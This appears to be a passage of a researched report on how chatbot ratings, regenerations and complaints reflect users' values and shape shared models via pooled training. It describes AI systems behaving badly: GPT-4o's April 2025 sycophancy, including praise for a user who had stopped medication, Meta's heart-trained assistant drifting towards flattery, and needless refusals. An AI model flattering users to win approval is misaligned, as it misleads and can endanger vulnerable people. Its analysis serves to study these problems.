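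It isn't clear whether memory systems read discarded drafts. OpenAI lists past chats among the sources of ChatGPT's memory, but a "past chat" could mean only the version the user kept or every version the product stored. Barry and Hines note that when a user edits an earlier message in ChatGPT or Claude, the old branch remains available. If a product stores discarded drafts in the same way, its memory system could read them, but storage alone doesn't show that it does.

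Users could test whether a chatbot's memory includes discarded answers by making a harmless request. Someone could ask for an unusual name for an imaginary village, regenerate the answer several times, keep one name and note the others. In a new chat with memory on, she could then ask which village names had come up before. If the chatbot listed the discarded ones, its memory probably included them. Because the same model may invent the same name twice, she should also repeat the test from an account where those names had never appeared.

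## How much does a low rating say about a person's values?

Even a product that kept every discarded draft and rating would need a way to infer what the user meant by them. A thumbs-down shows that something displeased her, but not which part of the answer was at fault, why she objected or what she would have preferred.

### What a click leaves out

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to arrange care for her elderly mother while keeping her job. The 600-word answer gets the rules on unpaid leave wrong, refuses to discuss her mother's medication, has a sentimental tone, and assumes that she will do the caring and her brother won't. She clicks thumbs-down. An engineer who reads the conversation can find five possible reasons for the rating, including the answer's length, but only the assumption about who will do the caring is clearly about her values. If the engineer guesses that she found the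 answer too long, the next version may be shorter but still assume that daughters will do the caring.

A user who gives a low rating may not be rating the chatbot's answer. When Frik and colleagues tested thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether the buttons applied to the text the AI had just written or to the whole feature. If the AI had also recommended products, some thought the buttons applied only to those.

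People who explain their ratings mostly mention things other than values. Scholar QA, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, answers scientific questions by summarising published papers. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) sorts 383 neutral or negative comments from its users. The most common topic was a lack of detail, followed by wrong or missing references, answers that missed the question, general quality, and problems with language or format. This isn't surprising, since few summaries of research papers would offend anyone's values. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), people chatted with an AI and wrote down what they thought of each answer. Depending on the topic, 69% to 76% of their reactions were plain approval and 9% to 14% concerned the relevance of the content. Smaller shares concerned style and scope.

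A regeneration is harder to interpret than a thumbs-down because the user may not be displeased. A novelist might want five opening lines to choose from, someone else might be curious whether the chatbot gives the same advice twice, and a user of a companion chatbot might want to see where else the story could go. In 2023, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to compare the drafts after a regeneration. Their answers were better evidence than the click because they showed which draft the user preferred. A provider that doesn't ask and treats every discarded draft as worse will infer false preferences from people who were only curious.

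### The chance that a thumbs-down signals a clash of values

The following figures are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers clash with a user's values, and she gives 60% of those a thumbs-down. She also gives a thumbs-down to 5% of the other answers, for other reasons. Out of 2,000 answers, 100 clash with her values and she marks down 60 of them. She marks down 95 of the remaining 1,900. So 60 of her 155 thumbs-downs signal a clash of values, or 39%. As a formula, this is

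P(clash | thumbs-down) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.39.

The user is 12 times as likely to give a thumbs-down to an answer that clashes with her values as to one that doesn't. Most of her thumbs-downs still go to answers that don't clash, because those answers are 19 times as common. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| What changes in the example | Chance that the click signals a clash |
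|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% |
| Only 1% of answers clash with her values | 11% |
| 20% of answers clash with her values | 75% |
| She marks down 15% of clashing answers, not 60% | 14% |
| She rates a tenth as often, whatever the reason | 39% |
| She regenerates 60% of clashing answers and 20% of the others | 14% |

The 75% figure might apply to someone whose companion chatbot has a character description that invites sexist remarks. Her thumbs-down is much better evidence about her values than the same click from someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets. The first 14% figure might apply to a user like the eBay participants who thought a harmful answer was too serious for a thumbs-down and looked for a way to report it. If people use the thumbs-down only for ordinary faults, a provider will find few moral objections among its ratings, even if its users have many.

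Several low ratings on the same theme are more informative than one. Suppose a user gives low ratings to two answers about how women should live, and either both answers clash with her values or neither does. If her other reasons for rating each answer low are unrelated, the second rating raises the chance of a clash from 39% to 88%. If she dislikes long answers and both are very long, the second rating adds much less information.

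### How often people rate, and who they are

Most answers get no rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers sent about 36,000 messages in the spring of 2025. They used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons about 200 times, or for 0.6% of messages. About 2% of conversations included a rating. The researchers think developers had little motivation to interrupt their work to give one.

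Scientists rate slightly more often. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied Asta, which includes Scholar QA and a tool for finding papers. Between February and August 2025, fewer than 2% of its reports got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Clicks through to papers were a better predictor than ratings of whether people would come back. During Scholar QA's first nine weeks, users gave 2,433 ratings on 30,200 questions, or about eight per hundred. That may overstate how many reports they rated, because each section of a report can have its own buttons. Since 85% of the ratings were positive, users gave about one thumbs-down for every 80 questions.

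These are all tools for work, and people who talk to a companion for hours may behave differently. ChatGPT users in the 2023 survey in *Constraining Participation* reported rating far more often. Among those who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. But they were recalling their own habits, and the question was about the share of uses that included a rating, not the share of answers they rated. Someone who rates one answer in every 20-answer conversation could truthfully say she rates every time.

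In the same survey, daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could. Over three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men. The sample was not representative, so these figures can't show who rates ChatGPT in general, but they do suggest that ratings come disproportionately from keen users.

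When ratings are this rare, a provider can learn almost nothing from a missing one. In the assumed example, 5% of all answers clash with the user's values. If she rates a tenth as often as in the original version, 4.7% of the answers she leaves unrated clash with them.

A thumbs-up can also be a poor guide to a person's values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied feedback that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as one where she lets the chatbot decide whether her partner is a bad person. In a separate analysis, the researchers found people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating records how someone feels about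 an answer when she reads it, and she may only discover later that acting on it went against her values.

### Is written feedback more useful?

Users who never click the thumbs buttons often react in the chat. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of each message that followed an answer. About 8% of all messages were classified as positive or negative reactions, 13 times as many as had ratings, and most of these reactions were negative. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's label matched theirs 75% of the time. But mood alone has the same drawback as a thumbs-down, since "this doesn't work" shows that the user is displeased and little else. Whether the content of a complaint helps is a more important question.

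Researchers disagree about this. Both sides study feedback that users type in the chat rather than button clicks, so their results apply only indirectly to ratings.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and LMSYS-chat-1M, which comes from a site where visitors compare AI models. They first labelled 109 conversations by hand. In these, users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake with or without correcting it, asked for missing information or, rarely, praised the answer. More than half of the users' messages late in a conversation contained feedback.

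The researchers then used an automatic detector to study a larger sample. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so they explain few of the complaints in these data. Praise was an unreliable guide to quality. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying when it should have refused.

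To see whether complaints could improve a model, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests where users had complained about the original answer. It wrote one set after reading the complaints and another after seeing only the requests. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with each kind of answer. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised Mistral's score from 5.77 to 6.32 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered the score from 51.7 to 31.8. Vicuna showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The researchers suggest that WildBench users state clearly what they want, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

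They also tried training on only the direction of the feedback, the closest match to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, whatever the user had written. When Vicuna was trained this way on LMSYS data, its MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09 and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved, but only slightly with LMSYS data.

Some of this noise may come from the detector rather than the users. In the conversations that the researchers had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the actual feedback.

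In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that feedback works and that the usual way of evaluating it hides the benefit. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash write four flawed versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential step. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each flawed answer, of the kind a user might type. Gemini and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the 2,000 flawed answers, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public conversation logs.

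| Complaints | Model that revised the answers | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| About planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| About planted errors | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| From real users | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| From real users | Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which of the two revisions was better. For the real complaints, it more often chose the one written without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time if Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 54% if Qwen had. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the researchers think the judge favored polish. They also found that a model is worse at judging an answer if it could not have corrected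 the error itself.

Poor judging could explain part of the earlier result. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, an automatic scorer chose between an answer written with the user's complaint in view and one written without it. The scorer preferred the answer that used the complaint only 19% of the time when it had not seen the complaint itself, but 48% when it had. Poor judging can't easily explain everything, though, because GPT-4 graded both MT-Bench and WildBench, and training on complaints helped on one and hurt on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models. They showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to, which is easier than using the complaint to teach a model to give other people better answers.

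Their results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. An AI checked whether each revision did what the complaint asked, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had read the complaint. With planted errors, the researchers knew the right fix, and the AI's verdicts agreed well with a human's (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24.

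Some runs of the experiment come close to testing a thumbs-down, because the complaint said little more than "wrong" or "nope". These complaints raised the share of planted errors that were fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, compared with 9 and 32 when the complaint explained how to fix the error. For answers with cause and effect swapped, Gemini did slightly worse after a bare "wrong" than with no feedback. Annotators checked 64 of these answers and confirmed the error in 92%. But someone who clicks thumbs-down on a correct answer because it offends her would prompt the model to fix a mistake that isn't there.

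The researchers also wanted to keep only the real complaints that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, so they used an AI filter, which discarded about half as too personal. Their example of a personal complaint is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, but for many vegans that request reflects a value. The study's encouraging results therefore come mostly from feedback about errors and omissions. Like the filter that Jin and colleagues used, this one probably removed much of what a product would need to learn one person's values.

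### Which values are at stake in real conversations

In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), Motnikar, Baum and colleagues examined real conversations to find out which values a career-advice chatbot had violated. A European public employment service had launched the chatbot, which was built on ChatGPT, in early 2024, and the public soon criticised it for false information and biased answers. From two months of logs, with 16,908 sessions, the researchers picked out 187 conversations in which users had mentioned something sensitive, such as an illness, a disability or money trouble. These conversations contained 593 answers.

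The researchers identified nine values and 32 ways the chatbot had failed to respect them. The most common failures, affecting about 26% of the answers, concerned what they call attentivity, which means keeping track of what the user has said. In one case, the chatbot suggested teaching to a user who no longer wanted to work as a teacher. Failures of clarity were the least common, at 6%.

Clarity and coherence are qualities of good writing more than things people consider important in life, but other items on the list are closer to values in that sense. Under "prudence", the researchers recorded that the chatbot assumed a user was a woman because of an interest in nursing, and suggested a career in dietetics to an overweight person. Under "sensitivity", they noted that it ignored a user's practical skills and proposed intellectual careers, and under "courtesy", that it could be patronising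 about mental health problems. It did not insult anyone outright, unlike many of the companions in the complaints on Reddit. A user might feel belittled by answers like these without being able to name the value they went against.

To identify these failures, the coders read whole conversations with a shared list of definitions and recorded 1,034 problems. They then met to compare notes, merged categories, settled disagreements and dropped cases they no longer considered problems, which left 585. Engineers who have only a thumbs-down would have to guess at distinctions that even trained readers disagreed about.

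The researchers made these judgements themselves, so the study doesn't show which answers users would have marked down. They counted "It's never too late!" as misplaced encouragement, but a 50-year-old who had just lost her job might have been glad to read it. They also deliberately chose the sensitive conversations, so the 26% can't be used in place of the 5% in the assumed example.

### Asking users for the reason

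A company can make a thumbs-down less ambiguous by asking what was wrong. Frik and colleagues studied how well companies do this. Around March 2025, they inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several of eBay's own tools. Eight had no way for users to give feedback on the AI. The researchers then had 24 eBay employees, among them designers, engineers and lawyers, assess the feedback tools of 12 products in detail.

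Many of the faults they found would make it harder to report a clash of values. The menus of reasons always covered topics like relevance and accuracy, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put those a level deeper in the menu. Some allowed only one reason, so the woman who asked about her mother's care would have had to choose between reporting the error and reporting the assumption about daughters. Others used jargon such as "overactive refusal". Labels such as "Helpful" and "Dislike" may also steer people towards usefulness or taste and away from ethical concerns. Most of the products didn't indicate whether feedback would change the answers for everyone or only for the person who gave it.

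The researchers built a prototype for eBay that kept the thumbs and added a form. The user could choose any number of eight reasons, write a comment, or send the thumbs-down alone. After sending it, she saw a thank-you message and had six seconds to withdraw the feedback. Most of the 13 eBay users who tried the prototype liked having a list of reasons, and some thought it made the company more likely to act on their feedback. But many didn't realise they could choose more than one reason.

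The options about values were among the hardest to word. Some participants couldn't see how "Stereotyping or bias" would apply to eBay, and those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger. The researchers recommended replacing three options with two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". eBay plans to base a new feedback form on the prototype, but the researchers did not test whether the form produces more accurate reports than a plain thumbs-down. eBay funded the work and employs two of the four researchers, though the other two ran the user tests.

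In the assumed example, a tick beside "Offensive or biased" would raise the chance of a value clash well above 39%, but it would not show which value was involved. A user angry that her companion told her to obey her husband would tick that box, and so might a user angry that his companion called obedience old-fashioned. A comment would tell them apart, but only 29% of the ChatGPT users in the 2023 survey had ever written one.

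## When ratings train the shared model, whose values does it move towards?

A provider can train on ratings without knowing what users meant by them. If two users object to opposite remarks about obedience, their ratings can end up in the same training data and push the model in opposite directions. The resulting model depends on how many people rate on each side, how often they do it, and how much weight the provider gives approval relative to its other goals.

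### From a click to a new model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes Meta's whole process for training its assistant on heart reactions. Users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. The engineers selected a million answers so that 10% had a heart. In the raw data, a predictor could have been right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart.

They then took a small language model and replaced its last layer with one that produces a single number, the probability that an answer will get a heart. The predictor's input is the answer and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation. It gets no other information about the user, so it learns what people in general tend to love in that kind of conversation.

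The engineers then combined the heart predictor's score with scores for helpfulness and safety from two other models, which were trained on expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The heart predictor had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three versions of the assistant. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, the program kept the one with the highest score, and an update made such answers more likely. A penalty stopped the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

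Meta then tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The versions differed only in this weight, so the test is unusually clear evidence that users' reactions can change how a model behaves.

The change was mostly in tone, with the assistant becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. People often gave a heart as they were leaving, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of such answers rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the aggressive version. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, although no user had asked for shorter conversations.

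### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o similarly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. The company had often found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update combined it with other changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

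A small example with invented scores shows how this can happen without any rater changing their mind. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of c, the totals are

honest: 1.0 + 0.2c
flattering: 0.6 + 0.9c

Training favours the honest answer as long as c is below 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. Above that, it pushes the model towards flattery. Weakening the main signal has the same effect as raising c.

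Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, described a sharper disagreement. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but lost the argument when tests showed that users kept coming back. Such tests were a weak safeguard here because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to pass a test that counts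 them, and OpenAI judges its tests partly by thumbs, by which of two answers users prefer, and by how much people use the product.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which took effect quickly because it altered the context of every conversation without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick". It also told someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them.

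It is hard to say how much of this the thumbs ratings caused. Meta compared its model with a version trained without hearts, but neither of OpenAI's two accounts makes a similar comparison for thumbs. Georgetown Law cites an OpenAI model designer who said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some of the trouble began before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

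Whatever the exact share, no user had chosen the result. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a kind word about her business plan is approving that answer, not asking ChatGPT to praise everybody's plans, let alone encourage a stranger to stop his medication. A user who had marked down every flattering answer got the same update as everyone else. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may well be an improvement, but the company still decides how to weigh the clicks.

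### Regenerations and stars at Chai

Companies had been using ratings and regenerated answers for years. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested regenerations and star ratings at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to characters. They trained predictors on users' past behaviour. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. This did not change the weights of the chatbot's model, GPT-J, which is very small by today's standards. The effect on the user was still much the same as training, because the replies she saw were chosen based on many other people's reactions.

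In a thirty-day test on new users, using a predictor to avoid replies people would regenerate raised the share still active on day 30 by about 25%, compared with using no predictor. Using a predictor to favour replies people would answer raised it by only 12%, although conversations became much longer. Using both raised it by 30%. Regenerations evidently carried information about satisfaction that conversation length did not.

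The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Choosing replies that were unlikely to get one or two stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. Choosing replies that were likely to get four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Low ratings were therefore more useful, at least for keeping people talking. Irvine and colleagues measured engagement throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether the characters became any less offensive.

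### What a pool does with a minority

Suppose a million people each compare two answers to a question about marriage. Answer A appeals to 80% of them and answer B to 20%. A scoring model fitted to these choices sets its scores so that the predicted share matches the real one:

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)) = 0.8

Solving for the difference gives

score of A − score of B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

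A gets this lead for everyone, including the 200,000 people who prefer B.

Suppose one of those 200,000 people rates B above A fifty more times. The lead falls by 0.00025, to ln(800,000 / 200,050), and the predicted share of people who prefer A falls from 80% to 79.996%. If a provider uses ratings only to train the shared weights, a companion user who rates responses for months has roughly this much effect.

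Training can then make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Suppose the model starts by giving A and B equally often, and training keeps the highest-scoring of four drafts, as Meta's did. B survives only when all four drafts are B, which happens 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6%. If the model learned to copy what the program kept, A's share would rise from 50% to 94% after one round and above 99.9% after a second. A 51% majority would have the same effect as a larger one, because only the order of the scores matters. In practice, the penalty for drifting and the other reward signals limit this effect.

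The pooled score also doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or each person's preference varies. A lead of 1.39 would fit a population in which four people in five always prefer A, but it would equally fit one in which everybody prefers A four times out of five, depending on their mood. Giving everyone A makes sense in the second case, but in the first it disappoints the same 200,000 people every time.

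A model that represents disagreement would keep separate scores for the two camps, or for each person. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) describes several such proposals, including predicting each rater's judgement individually, building models that can answer from a chosen perspective, and offering several reasonable answers. The product could then give B to a user who has shown that she prefers it.

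Separate scores would also reveal compromises. Suppose A satisfies its supporters completely (a score of 1) and everyone else not at all (0), while a third answer, C, scores 0.7 with both groups. A provider that maximises the average score will choose A, which averages 0.8 to C's 0.7. One that wants the least satisfied group to do as well as possible will choose C, and more ratings can't settle which rule is right.

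An ordinary scoring model can pick up some information about the user because it takes the conversation as input. If people who prefer B often mention their faith, and there are enough of them in the data, the model can learn to score B higher when a user mentions theirs. Kirk and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the small gap between their pooled and personal models. But the model can only adjust in this way for people whose values show in what they type.

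Some of Meta's data suggest that a pooled score may capture little about one person's preferences. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies from AI characters. Training a scoring model on these judgements raised its accuracy from 67% to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but barely changed how often it agreed with a randomly chosen annotator, which was 59% before training and 59% to 60% after. The annotators' disagreements probably reflect both carelessness and real differences in taste.

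### Who clicks, and when

The pool counts ratings, and some people give many more of them than others. If supporters of B rate four times as often as supporters of A, A's lead becomes

ln(800,000 / 200,000) + ln(1 / 4) = 0,

and the two answers tie. If they rate five times as often, B wins, with a fifth of the users behind it. Ratings are rare enough for such differences to be plausible, and Haddad and colleagues point out that the people who rate reports from the research tool Asta are self-selecting.

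The mix of raters can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations and found that the personal topics where a chatbot is most likely to take over someone's judgement, such as relationships, made up a growing share over the year. This may be because better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people click to complain about them. A model trained on the later ratings would learn more from people in personal difficulties, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

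A provider does not have to train its model directly on users' raw approval. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to conversations of this kind, but a scoring model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not strongly favour them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the scoring model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement. The prompts were artificial, so the result is weak evidence about real conversations, but it suggests that a provider's other training data can weaken the effect of its raters' preferences.

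The timing of ratings also matters. Meta's developers found that users of its AI characters often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. A predictor trained on these clicks scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. Because some kinds of conversation attract far more positive reactions than others, a predictor could also predict reactions accurately by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the reply. Nie and colleagues therefore concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward.

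The version that disappointed users in its live trial had beaten its predecessor in 71% of automatic comparisons based on user traffic, but in only 44% of those based on internal traffic. It also used far more emoji. After that, the developers treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Engineers choose which conversations go into the pool before training starts. Meta capped each character at 3% of its sample and balanced the sample by region and language. When the developers selected prompts with low average scores, role-play and romance turned up four times too often, so they switched to another method. Where such safeguards are weak, concentrated feedback from a few users can have outsized effects.

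The pooled ratings served Hindi speakers badly, for example. Meta's characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the scoring model was biased towards the English replies. The developers collected extra comparisons to correct this bias and added examples of the failures to the training data. On a set of difficult test conversations, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. A reply's language is much easier to check than its fit with someone's values, but the developers still had to notice the problem and gather data from the group concerned. A provider is less likely to notice that it is neglecting people who share a moral view but no language or region.

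### Changing the raters

Ali and colleagues tested what happens when different people supply the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, so that many would be objectionable. Participants rated how toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful each answer was on a five-point scale. In about 85% of cases, people who rated the same answer on the same quality did not all give the same score.

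Ratings differed between some social groups. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them over a quarter higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than a difference in points.

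The researchers then trained seven small open models on feedback from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Changing only who did the rating had modest effects. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by nearly as much.

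GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores may fit one group's view of emotional awareness better than another's, so they don't show that some groups give better feedback. The scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whose view the experts shared. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users than its score suggests.

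A separate model for each group would not give individuals what they want either. Agreement about toxicity within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a woman disagreed with most other women about an answer, their ratings would still outweigh hers in a model trained only on women's ratings.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference than whose ratings they used.

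| What the models learned from | Fall in toxicity score compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Every rating, including conflicting ones | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information, which voting discards. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gives roughly three times as many examples as keeping one per answer, and requiring agreement discards about 85% of the answers. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all. Even though the researchers rounded each average to a whole point, the result still reflects some of the disagreement. If two raters give an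 answer 5 and a third gives it 1, the rounded average is 4, whereas the majority rating is 5, the same as if all three had given it 5.

A similar loss occurs when people can only click thumbs up or down. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than training on the same ratings converted to two categories. The conversion also dropped neutral ratings, so the better-performing model was again trained on more data. The participants were paid to rate answers they had not asked for, and they would differ from users of a real product in other ways too.

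### When users object to the same thing

Pooling looks much better when almost all raters agree. Suppose a companion uses a slur in some of its replies. If 95% of the people who compare such a reply with a civil one prefer the civil one, its lead is ln 19, or about 2.9, and training will strongly discourage the slur. Everyone who objects to the slur benefits, including people who have never rated anything and people who meet the companion after the update. In such a case, the companion user who gave low ratings to help others had the right idea.

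The objectors don't need to be a majority. Suppose 2% of raters always mark down a phrase that demeans them, and the other 98% don't care and choose between the two replies at random. The civil reply then wins 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 51% of comparisons. Its lead is only two percentage points, but over a million comparisons a lead that size is very unlikely to arise by chance. A minority can therefore prevail when the other raters are indifferent, though it loses when they want the opposite. Even when they are indifferent, an unrelated preference, such as a general liking for longer or more cheerful replies, could outweigh such a small lead.

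Ratings may not discourage even a slur if most of the people who see it asked for it. Meta's predictor of heart ratings sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Removing some of these examples from the data barely helped, so the engineers relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias.

Meta's AI characters show a deployed model improving on complaints that many people share. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. On prompts from real users, needless refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. But trained annotators supplied the main reward, and they were routinely asked about needless refusals, so these improvements can't be attributed to users' ratings.

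The same annotators marked replies that broke a character's instructions, and rewrote replies when neither of the two options followed them. By the eighth version, such violations had fallen from 26.6% to 5.8% in conversations where testers mildly challenged the character. This training changed the shared weights, but it lets users steer the model towards different values. One person can write a character who respects her independence and another a character who defends tradition, and the same model will follow both descriptions more faithfully. A user whose values few others hold may gain more from this improvement than from any number of ratings.

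## Should a chatbot's values follow one person's ratings?

If a company built a chatbot that learned each user's values from their ratings, using a preference vector or another per-user method, a woman who marked down sexist remarks would get fewer of them, and a man who marked down every objection to his sexist jokes would get fewer objections. The same calculation would produce both changes. To treat these two users differently, the company would need a standard that doesn't come from their ratings.

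### Why one default can't suit everyone

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the principle that no single person or institution should decide how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document describing the behaviour it wants. The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of it where they didn't.

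A default that most people accept can still be wrong for the rest. In the earlier example of a million people and a question about marriage, 80% preferred answer A and already got it. If the chatbot gave everyone their preferred answer, only the 200,000 who preferred B would benefit. So people offended by the default have the most to gain from a chatbot that adapts to them.

Fan and colleagues also argue that users have no direct control over what developers do with their feedback. They distinguish top-down methods, in which developers start from moral theories or written principles, from bottom-up methods, in which a model learns from people's behaviour and feedback. In their view, technical experts run both kinds, usually with one general standard for everyone. They define agency as the degree to which people can make decisions and act in line with their own values. By this definition,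 a woman whose companion is polite only because the provider made it so still lacks agency, since the provider could change it back.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for letting people adjust its models. An earlier version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) described the assistant as "a tool designed to empower users and developers". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says it wants AI that more people can "help shape". If a chatbot is a tool, the person using it has a good claim to decide how it behaves.

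This claim is strongest in a private conversation, such as a role-play that nobody else will read. It is weaker when a manager uses the chatbot to assess job applicants, because the applicants also have an interest in the values it applies. Even in private, ratings express a person's values well only if she approves of answers that fit them.

### When approval and benefit come apart

People sometimes give high ratings to advice that will harm them. In 2024, Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns from simulated users who give positive or negative feedback, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some of these users, whom the researchers called "gameable", favoured short-term benefits over their long-term interests.

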